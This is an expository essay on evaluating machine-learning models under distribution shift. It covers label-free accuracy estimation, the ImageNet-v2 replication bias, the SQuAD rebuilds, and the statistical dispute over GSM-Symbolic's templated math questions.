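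These pairs aren't a random sample of the places where people use models, and the 87.2% covers only large falls, so it provides little evidence about a model that loses 2 points.

Missing features may also account for many of the changes in how inputs relate to the outcome. When Liu and colleagues added a variable for the ability to speak English, the drop in score from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Most of the apparent change in how income relates to a person's characteristics came from a difference in English ability, which the model had lacked. If the inputs leave much of a gap unexplained, it is therefore worth asking people who know both places what the data leave out.

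Liu and colleagues expect strong changes in the relation to be rarer for images and text, because the pixels or words usually contain most of what a person needs to give the correct answer. They didn't test this. A question about a tax threshold that doesn't mention the year is one exception, since the answer depends on the year.

### When the target has no correct answers

Without correct answers for the target, the analyst can still predict a score but can't calculate the remainder. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that no method can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target unless assumptions about the shift leave only one possible relation between the target's inputs and answers. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the source and of the target's inputs.

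Suppose 20% of the patients at a clinic have an infection. Of the infected patients, 80% have a fever, and so do 10% of the others. A model that predicts infection whenever a patient has a fever is right for 88% of patients. At a second clinic, 66% of patients have a fever, compared with 24% at the first, and nobody has tested them for the infection.

If a nurse sends feverish patients to the second clinic, the change is covariate shift. Two thirds of patients with a fever have the infection, as before, and the model's accuracy is 76.2%. If there is an outbreak, the infection has become more common, but infected patients are as likely to have a fever as before. This is *label shift*. The 66% fever rate then implies that 80% of patients have the infection, and accuracy is 82%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so the analyst can choose the right estimate only by knowing how patients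 reached the clinic.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) makes a weaker assumption, allowing the labels and a few features to shift together, and proves that the data still determine the model's performance under certain conditions.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate accuracy on the target data from the model's confidence. If a model is right on 90% of source records, the analyst finds the confidence level that 90% of those records exceed. If only 82% of target records exceed the same level, she estimates an accuracy of 82%. In their experiments, mostly on images, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But their proof implies that the method must fail for some shifts. For example, when a tax threshold moves, the model's confidence doesn't change, so the estimate stays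 at 90% while the real accuracy falls.

Automatic monitors face the same limit. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to raise an alarm only when a shift harms the model. It applies to networks that learn a new table from examples without retraining. The monitor briefly adjusts the last part of the network to try to make it change its predictions on the new records while still giving correct answers on some old ones. If the adjusted network does both unusually well, the new records probably lie outside the region the network has learned, and the monitor raises an alarm.

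The monitor did well on 14 datasets, but the proofs cover less than the experiments. With 99 calibration batches and a cut-off of 0.05, the false-alarm rate is at most 6% as long as the new inputs come from the old distribution. A harmless shift violates that condition, so the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms in the situation the monitor was designed for. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the monitor can detect sufficiently severe shifts, but they report that a condition the proof requires failed on all ten datasets where they estimated it. In their main comparison, they also chose one setting using data they knew had shifted, which someone monitoring a new model wouldn't have.

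If the analyst can get correct answers for even 100 randomly drawn target records, she can estimate the score with a standard error of about 4 points, without assuming anything about the shift. Records that users complained about would not work, because they overrepresent failures.

### A bound from a classifier's accuracy

If the chance of passing on each kind of input stays the same, a model's overall pass rate can't change by more than the *total variation distance* between the old and new inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. A classifier that tells old inputs from new ones may therefore seem to offer a way to bound the fall in pass rate without correct answers.

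Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* that the distance equals 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the best possible classifier on equal numbers of old and new inputs. They trained a classifier to tell apart driving scenarios from different weeks, and it was right 53.4% of the time. If that is the best possible accuracy, the change in inputs could move any pass rate by at most 6.8 percentage points.

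But the same proof shows that a trained classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance. A poor classifier makes the two sets of inputs look more alike than they are, and with one that guesses at random, the supposed limit on any change in pass rate would be zero. In the paper's checks with other classifiers and training procedures, average accuracy for the weekly comparison ranged from 52.6% to 57.7%, which would put that limit between 5 and 15 points.

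In the paper's own simulation, the rate moved by 6.3 points, which is more than the supposed limit of 6.2 points calculated from a classifier with 53.1% accuracy. The excess is small enough to be noise in the accuracy estimate. However, the formulas for the simulated distributions give a true distance of a little under 10 points, so the best possible classifier would have been right nearly 55% of the time, and the trained one missed part of the difference between the distributions.

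Even a valid limit may give little information about the actual change. In the real weekly comparison, the rate of uncomfortable driving events was 6.24% in one period and 6.08% in the other, a difference of 0.16 percentage points. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a detectable change in the scenarios may not change a given performance measure by as much.

They also use reweighting to predict the event rate. Over three days with about 90,000 scenarios each, the rate rose from 1.100% to 1.149% and then 1.176%. Reweighting the first day's scenarios gave predictions of 1.141% and 1.165% for the other two days, within 1% of the observed values. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the second and third days differ from the first by only about 1.0 and 1.5 standard errors, even if all scenarios are independent, so there may have been no real change to predict.

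Another problem is that the scenario descriptions include the car's own speed and acceleration, and Lu and colleagues calculate discomfort partly from the car's motion. Weights based on such descriptions can reproduce the new event rate whatever caused it to change. This matters less in these tests, where the driving software stayed the same, but the method is meant to compare software versions. If a new version brakes harder, weighting could adjust for the braking as if it were a difference in road conditions and remove the effect the tester wants to measure. A safer comparison would use only what the car encountered before it acted, such as the road layout and the starting positions of other vehicles.

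## When an old test set is rebuilt: ImageNet-v2 and SQuAD

Scores on a test may be too high after developers have tuned models against it for years. To check, researchers can build a second test by the same procedure and run the existing models on it. If the copy is faithful, only sampling noise or tuning to the old test can explain a lower score. But a faithful copy is hard to make. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition test, random errors in one measurement made the new images harder than the old ones, and the same measurement failed to show the difference. The models they tested are now out of date, but the same mistake can happen in any rebuilt test.

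### Copying ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". Its makers gathered candidate images from the web and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to pick the ones that showed the right object. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated this process to make ImageNet-v2, a new test set of 10,000 images, ten per class. They took photographs from Flickr, one of ImageNet's sources, and used only those from a similar period. They then showed workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select every image that contained a given object.

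An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who select it. An image with a low frequency is probably confusing or mislabeled. At least ten workers judged each image, and the grids included some of ImageNet's own images, so the team could measure frequencies for the old test set too. For each class, they then chose new images to match the old frequencies. If 40% of the old goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would come from that range. The new images had an average frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old ones, so they seemed slightly easier, if anything.

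The models still did worse on the new images, most of them by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. That drop is more than 20 standard errors, so sampling noise can't explain it.

Recht and colleagues also built two easier tests from the same pool of photographs. They reviewed all three tests by hand and removed images with wrong labels.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
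| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to ImageNet's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Accuracy differed by 14 points between test sets drawn from the same pool with the same kind of label check. A fairly small error in matching the frequencies could therefore lower accuracy substantially.

### How matching favors lucky images

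Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching did contain such an error. An image's *true* selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it, and ten workers give only an estimate. If nine of them select an image, its true frequency may be 0.9, or it may be lower and the image was lucky. By Bayes' rule,

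p(true frequency | votes) ∝ p(true frequency) · p(votes | true frequency).

Of the last two factors, only the first depends on where the image came from. A filter had already removed most of the doubtful images from ImageNet, but the Flickr pool still had its doubtful images. An image with nine votes is therefore more likely to have received them by chance if it came from the pool.

Suppose the true frequencies average 0.6 in the old test and 0.4 in the pool. In both, they follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With this spread, the source's average counts as much as five extra votes. For an image that nine of ten workers selected, the expected true frequency is

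- (5 × 0.6 + 9)/(5 + 10) = 0.80 if it came from the old test,
- (5 × 0.4 + 9)/(5 + 10) = 0.73 if it came from the pool.

If the analyst matches the votes perfectly, both sets average six votes out of ten, but their true averages are 0.60 and 0.53. The difference is 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points, whatever the number of votes. The votes on any given image are right on average, but the analyst introduces a bias by using them to choose the images.

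Choosing more images doesn't reduce the difference, because the expected error is the same for each one. Using more workers does, since with n workers the difference is 1/(n + 5), or 2.2 points with 40 workers and about 1 point with 100. Engstrom and colleagues analyze a similar model, in which the pool follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β and the old test follows one with parameters α + 1 and β. They show that the matched set is a mixture of the two, with the unfiltered pool making up (α + β)/(n + α + β) of it. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, that share is 29%.

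They compare the problem to matching fair coins with rigged ones that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that came up heads each time. The two piles now have identical records, and the coins can be told apart only by flipping them again. Similarly, a two-sample test on the votes used for matching would find no difference, because the matching made those votes agree.

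### Asking new workers

Engstrom and colleagues showed ImageNet-v2 and part of ImageNet to new workers, with 40 judging each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. By this measure, ImageNet-v2 was about 4.5 points harder, though its images had looked about 2 points easier in the original votes.

Both averages were higher than before, probably because the team paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. The workers couldn't tell which set an image came from, so the change in workers is unlikely to have created the gap between the sets. Three checks on the original votes also point to the bias:

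- With five workers' votes per image instead of ten, repeating the matching gave an accuracy gap of 14 points instead of 12. Noisier votes made the copy harder, as the argument predicts.
- When the team matched on five votes and kept the rest aside, the copy had an average frequency of 0.71 on the votes used for matching but 0.69 on the others. ImageNet's average was 0.71 on both.
- When they first removed doubtful images from the pool, using separate votes, models scored about 3 points higher on the matched set, although its measured frequencies were almost the same. If matching had worked, the choice of pool would have made no difference.

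To find out how much of the accuracy drop came from this error, they reweighted the ImageNet-v2 results, much as an analyst reweights source records to split a score gap. Let g(s) be a model's accuracy on new images with true frequency s, and let p₁(s) describe how common that frequency is in ImageNet. The adjusted accuracy is

∫ g(s) · p₁(s) ds.

Nobody can observe s directly, so they estimated this quantity in three ways.

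| Correction | Average gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 (points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting by the votes of 40 workers | 5.7 |
| The same, with a jackknife | 4.6 |
| Statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The first correction treats the 40 votes as exact, so it repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. The *jackknife* leaves out one worker at a time and estimates the remaining bias from how much the result changes. The last method assumes that the true frequencies follow a mixture of three beta distributions and that the votes on an image are independent draws. It attributes 8.1 of the 11.7 points to the difference in selection frequency.

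The evidence that the bias exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. The original votes alone are enough to show the bias, but ten votes per image are too few to estimate the full correction. The 3.6 figure therefore depends on the new workers and the assumed distributions, although the result held up when the team varied the number of parameters.

### What the correction says about the models

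The 8.1 points come from a real shift in the inputs. The models made more mistakes on ImageNet-v2 and would make them again on similar images. But much of the loss came with images in which fewer people recognized the object, so we can't conclude that the models lose 12 points on images just like the old ones.

Selection frequency is an imperfect measure of how hard an image is for people, because accepting a suggested label is easier than choosing one from 1,000. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, another image test they rebuilt, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for models as on the old ones. If the same were true of ImageNet-v2, more of the drop would count as fragility.

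The other 3.6 points may have several causes. Engstrom and colleagues point out that some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show. Their model ignores this, and correcting for it might explain more of the gap. Standards may also have changed between the two projects. One group of workers approved ImageNet's images years ago, and a second group's judgments were later used to match them, while the new images only had to satisfy the second group.

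A later explanation concerns the labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so if a picture shows a desk and a laptop, a model that names the unlabeled object is marked wrong. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, a 2024 paper, attributes the drop to a larger share of such pictures in ImageNet-v2. Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, cite an earlier study that suggested the same cause. Matching on selection frequency would not remove this difference, because the instructions told workers to select an image even if it contained other objects. This explanation may overlap with the one by Engstrom and colleagues, so the shares of the gap attributed to each can't simply be added.

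Some labels are also wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) selects ImageNet-v2 images that many of 66 models get wrong, then tests 36 other models on them. In one version of this screen, 49% of the other models' errors were on mislabeled images, but that share applies only to the selected images. Wrong labels could explain part of the gap between the two tests only if they are more common in ImageNet-v2 than in ImageNet.

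### Overfitting to a reused test

Part of the gap could also come from *adaptive overfitting*, which happens when developers use the same test to choose among many versions of a model. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent mistakes on a test of 1,000 questions. The best will score about 92.4% by luck and fall back to about 90% on a new test. Developers who keep the highest scorer are selecting on a noisy measurement, as also happened when images were matched for ImageNet-v2.

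Recht and colleagues split the gap between an old score and a new one into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on the old source) + (true accuracy on the old source − true accuracy on the new source) + (true accuracy on the new source − new score).

The difference between a model's scores on the old and new tests has three parts. The first includes overfitting to the old test, the second is the effect of a shift, and the third is sampling noise in the new test. A single model's two scores can't separate the first two parts, so the researchers compared models. If overfitting had grown over the years, later models would have gained more on the old test than on the new one. Instead, each percentage point gained on ImageNet came with a gain of about 1.1 points on ImageNet-v2.

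This is evidence against overfitting that gets worse over time, but not against overfitting that lowers every model's new score by the same amount. The correction by Engstrom and colleagues also lowers the figure to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the later models' apparent advantage on the new images may have come from the faulty matching. Recht and colleagues say that ruling out a constant drop from overfitting would probably require a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old one.

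### A copy of SQuAD from the same source

SQuAD is a reading test in which a model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage by selecting words from the passage. John Miller's doctoral thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), describes four new versions. (He is not the Miller whose formulas for error bars appear earlier.) One version used Wikipedia again, and the others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. The team followed nearly the same procedure for all four, so the new Wikipedia version shows the effect of rebuilding the test, and the other three show the combined effect of rebuilding it and changing the source.

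For the new Wikipedia test set, the team drew 48 articles at random from the same list of 10,000 used for SQuAD, and took the text as it stood in about June 2016, when SQuAD came out. They also matched passage lengths to SQuAD's. Length has no measurement error, so this step could not introduce the bias that came from matching images on votes, which favored images that had received high votes by chance.

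*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the project, covers more than 100 models, compared with 25 in the thesis. Both use F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The thesis also reports exact matches, which give no credit for partial overlap.

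| Source of the new passages | Fall in F1, 25 models | Fall in exact matches, 25 models | Fall in F1, over 100 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.3 to 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| New York Times | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Reddit | 12.6 | 18.3 | 14.0 |
| Amazon | 14.0 | 20.7 | 17.4 |

The entries are averages, except that the first one gives the range for six models that the thesis lists.

If the Wikipedia copy is faithful, the shift term in the formula is close to zero, and the drop of about 1.5 points comes only from overfitting and noise. Years of reuse can then have inflated the scores only slightly. This conclusion could still be wrong if two errors canceled, for example if the models had overfitted but the new questions happened to be easier.

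Human scores make this less likely. Members of the team answered about 1,000 questions from each test, and their average fell from 95.1 on the old Wikipedia questions to 92.4 on the new ones. They had not tuned their answers to the old test, but their scores dropped as much as the best models' did. This suggests that the new questions were, if anything, slightly harder or had less consistent reference answers, although with only 1,000 questions the difference could still be due to chance.

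Even the fall of 1.5 points may be noise. Miller and colleagues give the new Wikipedia scores an average 95% margin of ±0.6 points, but the 7,938 questions come from only 48 articles. The old test has 9,533 questions from 46 articles. If scores on two questions about the same article had a correlation of 0.02, the margin for the difference between the tests would be about ±1.8 points. Testing 100 models doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they all answered questions about the same articles.

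Miller's thesis also suggests why reusing a test set may do so little damage. Models tested on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 make very similar predictions, and the thesis proves that such similarity protects against overfitting. In the example with 100 models, the best one scored 92.4% because each model's score varied independently by chance. If they all made the same mistakes, they would all get the same score, and choosing the best would not inflate it.

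### What changed with the source

The Wikipedia copy also gives a baseline for the other three tests. On average, the models' exact-match scores fell no more on the New York Times than on new Wikipedia articles, so the averages are no evidence that newspaper text itself was a problem. Without the Wikipedia copy, an analyst might have blamed the whole 4.7-point fall on the New York Times test on the change of source. The falls on Reddit and Amazon are far larger than the one produced by repeating the procedure on Wikipedia.

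Human scores fell by only about 3 F1 points on Reddit and Amazon, so most of the models' losses there can't be due to questions that people also found harder. The evidence of fragility is much stronger for these two sources than for ImageNet-v2.

The team could not identify which feature of the text caused the losses. Reweighting the old results by type of answer, such as names, dates and numbers, predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points on Reddit, but the 25 models in the thesis lost 12.6. Reweighting by sentence structure or by the kind of reasoning required also explained little. The models did lose less on questions for which several people had given identical answers, so part of the difficulty may come from questions with more than one reasonable answer.

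## When the tester generates new inputs: GSM-Symbolic

The teams that rebuilt ImageNet and SQuAD had to imitate a procedure that other people had carried out. A tester who generates new questions from the old ones avoids this, because she decides what changes and can write down the whole data-generating process. GSM-Symbolic generates school mathematics questions this way. Its critics started from the same scores but assumed a different process, and reached a different conclusion about the models.

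### One hundred templates

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, a popular collection of word problems that need only the four basic operations. Names and numbers in each template are variables with a range of allowed values. In one question, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the model has to work out that the tube held 14 balls. The team filled each template with new values 50 times, making 5,000 variants in 50 sets, each with one variant of every template.

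They tested 25 models on the originals and on all 50 sets. Scores varied from set to set, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9b and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 21 also did better on the originals than on the average variant set, often by more than one standard deviation. They suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesized that the models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

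### How much the scores should vary

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts 2025) describes a process in which someone draws a template, then draws values for it, and the model gets the resulting question right or wrong. If a model gets a share p of such questions right, its score on 100 independent questions follows a *binomial distribution*, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin, with a standard deviation of √(100p(1 − p)).

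For Gemma2-9b, p is 0.791 and the binomial standard deviation is 4.1 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 18 points, so a range of just over 12 points is not surprising. The table compares the binomial standard deviation with the one Mirzadeh and colleagues observed.

| Model | Score on originals | Average score on variants | Observed standard deviation | Binomial standard deviation |
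| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The scores vary less than the binomial distribution predicts, and this holds for all 25 models. Ivanova and colleagues attribute a similar discrepancy to the templates, which are the same in every set. If a model gets template t right with probability pₜ, the variance of its score is

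Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ) = 100p(1 − p) − Σ (pₜ − p)².

For Gemma2-9b, the observed variance is 8.9 and the binomial variance is 16.5. The difference of 7.6, which is 46% of the binomial variance, arises because some templates are harder than others. Answers to two variants of one template therefore have a correlation of about 0.46. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.46, or about 23.5, so the 5,000 variants give about as much evidence about school mathematics in general as 213 independent questions would.

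Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions of the questions by adding one or two clauses. Scores varied more on these versions, which they took as a sign that matching patterns had become harder. Ivanova and colleagues reply that binomial variance grows anyway as accuracy falls towards 50%, but this explains only part of the increase. With two added clauses, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell to 44.8%, which raises the binomial standard deviation from 3.8 to 5.0 points, but the observed standard deviation rose from 3.4 to 6.3. Scores on 100 independent questions should not vary that much. The sets may have contained fewer questions, or the model's mistakes may have clustered in certain sets.

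### Three error bars for one gap

Gemma2-9b-it scored 87 on the originals and 79.1 on the variants. The analyst's assumptions about the originals determine whether chance could produce this 7.9-point gap.

| Assumption | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score on the originals is exact | 0.4 | 18.7 |
| The originals and the variants are unrelated samples | 4.1 | 1.9 |
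| The originals are one more set from the same templates | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues made the first assumption. They used a one-sample t-test, which compares the average of the 50 variant scores with a fixed number, and found that nearly all the gaps they tested were significant. But a score only has to lie 0.85 points from the average to count as different, so this test would also reject about 78% of the variant sets, although they all came from one process.

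Ivanova and colleagues made the second assumption. They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would divide the right answers this unevenly between two unrelated samples. At the 0.05 cut-off, three models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Those 21 results are weak evidence that nothing changed, because with only 100 originals the test would detect a true fall from 85 to 79 roughly 30% of the time.

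The third assumption makes better use of the process. A hard template lowers the score on both the original and its variants, so differences between templates shouldn't count as noise in the gap. If the original values were an ordinary draw from the templates, the originals would be a 51st set, and the analyst could check whether its score is unusual among the 51. The same fall from 85 to 79 would then be significant about half the time. This method gives eight significant falls and one significant rise among 25 models when applied to the published averages and standard deviations, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result.

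The tester would need more templates to make the comparison much more precise. Even an unlimited number of variants would only reduce the standard error from 3.02 points to 2.99, because the noise comes mainly from having a single original per template. With 1,000 templates and five variants of each, the tester would still have 5,000 variants, but the standard error would be about 1 point. To do this, the tester would have to write 900 more templates.

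Some entries in the published table are probably mistakes. The table gives the same variant score, 25.6, to two versions of Gemma-7b that scored 50 and 33 on the originals. It also gives 74.6 to both versions of Llama3-8b, which scored 61 and 74. Two of the four significant results in Fisher's test come from these rows, a fall of 24 points for Gemma-7b and a rise of 14 for Llama3-8b. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran both models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma-7b scored 48.0 on the originals and 47.7 on the variants, and Llama3-8b fell from 55.0 to 47.4.

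### Pooling the models

Small falls in many models can add up to evidence. Ivanova and colleagues tested this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the models by the size of their change and checks whether the falls hold the higher ranks. Versions of one model tend to behave alike, so they picked one model from each of seven families. If nothing had changed, each model would be as likely to rise as to fall, which gives 2⁷, or 128, equally likely patterns of rises and falls. With the largest model from each family, six of the 128 are at least as lopsided as the observed one, so p = 0.047. With the smallest, ten are, so p = 0.078.

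They call this weak evidence of a fall, and it may be weaker than the p-values suggest, because all seven models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be a little easier than the average variant, every model would tend to score higher on them, and testing more models would not remove the bias. The same problem affected the comparison of many models on SQuAD, where all the models answered questions about the same few articles.

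### Should a model that understands a question ever vary?

In an appendix written after the criticism, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone should get either every version of a school mathematics question right or every version wrong, depending on whether they understand it. An ideal solver's score should therefore hardly vary when only the names change. But they report that Gemma2-9b failed some renamed versions of questions that it had solved in their original form.

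By this standard, one changed answer shows that a model is not ideal, without a significance test. But it doesn't show why the answer changed. Ivanova and colleagues point out that people who reason correctly still copy a number wrongly or forget to carry a digit. A model can also slip in one version of a problem and not in another, even though renaming the characters leaves the sums just as hard.

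When only the names changed, the models' scores on the original questions lay much closer to the center of the variant scores than when the numbers changed. Renaming therefore makes individual answers less predictable without lowering average accuracy much, while changing the numbers lowers it more. If users' names vary at random, the effect of renaming is noise in the score, although a user who gets a wrong answer because of a name still has reason to complain.

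### The new numbers were larger

The originals could stand out from the variants just because their values are not typical of what the templates generate. Ivanova and colleagues checked the template about the toys. It allows totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200 bouncy balls, but the original total is 62 and the original answer is 14, so the template can't generate the original question. The tester herself introduced this covariate shift toward larger numbers.

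To see how much this could matter, they measured how well two small models add numbers of different lengths. They used the results to estimate the chance that each model gets all three sums in the toy question right.

| Model | Ranges in the template | Ranges around the original values | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 86.6% | 4.5 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 98.2% | 99.0% | 0.8 |

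Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by 5.9 points across the whole test, so arithmetic could explain most of the fall if the other templates were like this one. But this is only one of 100 templates, and a model's accuracy in adding bare numbers may differ from its accuracy in adding the same numbers in a worked solution.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation. They acknowledged that three-digit answers were more common in the variants, but argued that modern models handle such numbers well. In solutions written by Gemma2-9b-it, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution needs three equations and errors are independent, this difference lowers the share of solutions without an arithmetic error from 96.7% to 95.0%. The reported fall was 7.9 points, so for this model arithmetic seems to explain a minor part, about 1.7 points.

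Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the texts of the originals and the variants, and found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.12, with a p-value below 0.001. The distance usefully describes the shift, but the p-value is too small because the test treats every number as an independent draw, while all 50 variants of a template draw their numbers from the same ranges.

A better test would compare each original question with the variants from its own template. The analyst could count the templates in which the original has smaller numbers than its typical variant. If the originals were ordinary draws, this would happen in about 50 of the 100 templates, and a count of 61 or more would be significant. She can also read the number ranges in the templates, which someone comparing two downloaded sets of questions can't do.

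### A mixed model

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's four and one that they couldn't get to run. They then analyzed the answers with a *mixed model*, a regression that allows some templates to be harder than others:

log(odds of a right answer) = b₀ + b₁V + uₜ.

The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, so b₁ measures the effect of being a variant. The term uₜ is how easy template t is for the model being tested. The regression assumes that the uₜ values are normally distributed and estimates their spread. Statisticians call uₜ a *random effect* because its values depend on which templates happened to be drawn, and b₁ a *fixed effect* because it is the same for all templates.

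Researchers usually report b₁ as an *odds ratio*, e^b₁, which is 1 if variants and originals are equally hard. For Phi-2 it was 0.23. If Phi-2 has a 50% chance of getting a question right in its original form, its chance on a variant is 19%. If the original chance is 95%, it drops to 81%. The chance hardly changes for questions that Phi-2 is almost certain to get right or almost certain to get wrong. Averaged over all the templates, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

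The regression assumes that being a variant shifts the log odds by the same amount in every template, which is unlikely. Długosz and colleagues therefore refitted it up to 2,000 times on resampled templates and took their confidence intervals and p-values from the results. If the shift differs greatly between templates, the estimates vary more between resamples and the intervals become wider.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant effect at the 0.05 cut-off, and all eight did worse on the variants. After Holm's correction for 20 tests, only Phi-2 remained significant. The first version of the paper reported ten significant models because it used a normal approximation instead of resampling. The two extra models were Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

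Chance alone would produce one significant fall on average, far fewer than the eight observed. Accuracy also fell in 19 of the 20 models, though often by very little. Holm's correction is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false alarm across all the models to 5%. The results are therefore evidence that accuracy fell in some of these models, but Phi-2 is the only one they reliably identify. The models' results are also not independent, because all the models answered the same original questions.

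### Adding the size of the numbers

To separate the effect of larger numbers, Długosz and colleagues added a second term to the regression, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question. This sum grows by one for each extra digit. The original toy question contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, for a sum of 5.1, and one of its variants contains 71, 47, 30 and 238, for a sum of 7.4. For Phi-3.5-mini, each one-unit increase in the sum multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.74. The larger numbers in this variant would therefore cut the odds roughly in half, lowering a 90% chance of a right answer to about 82%.

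The table shows the effect of being a variant before and after this adjustment, for the eight models with a significant effect.

| Model | Odds ratio before | Odds ratio after | p-value after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
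| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.207 |

Four of the eight effects are no longer significant after the adjustment, but this doesn't mean that larger numbers fully explain them. The adjustment would also make the estimates less precise, which can remove significance by itself, because variants tend to have larger numbers and the two influences are hard to separate. Gemma-2b's odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of its estimated effect remains. Larger numbers best explain the effect for Phi-3.5-mini, which shrank by about half in log odds.

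The measure of size is also crude. Długosz and colleagues note that it ignores fractions, decimals and how hard a particular sum is.

### Letting a computer do the sums

Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight models without requiring them to do arithmetic. The models wrote a short Python program for each question, and a computer ran it. Phi-2, which had fallen by 20 points, now scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. When it did the arithmetic itself but was given more structured example solutions, it still fell by 17 points. This is more direct evidence than the regression that arithmetic caused the fall, although writing a program also differs from writing a solution in other ways.

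Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B showed a significant fall only with the original style of prompt, and with that prompt the size of the numbers had no clear effect on them. For these two models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data, which is close to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed for all the models. But Długosz and colleagues reached this explanation by elimination, and they say they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to the format of the prompt.

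Some of the falls may also have disappeared because the team tried the new prompts only on models that had shown a significant fall with the original one. A large measured fall is partly luck, so it tends to shrink on a second measurement even if the prompt makes no difference. Running all 20 models with every prompt would have shown how much of the change to expect from this selection.

An error can also have more than one cause. Mistral-7B-Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from 158, instead of the other way round, and concluded that the question contained a mistake. Better arithmetic would not have corrected the order of the subtraction.

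The rerun also shows how much scores depend on the testing set-up. Its scores for supposedly the same models differed from the published ones by up to 22 points on the originals and 27 on the variants. Some of the difference may come from apparent mistakes in the published table, and Długosz and colleagues also suspect updated model files and small differences in formatting. Most of the disputed falls are below 10 points, so a tester shouldn't compare one study's score on the originals with another study's score on the variants.

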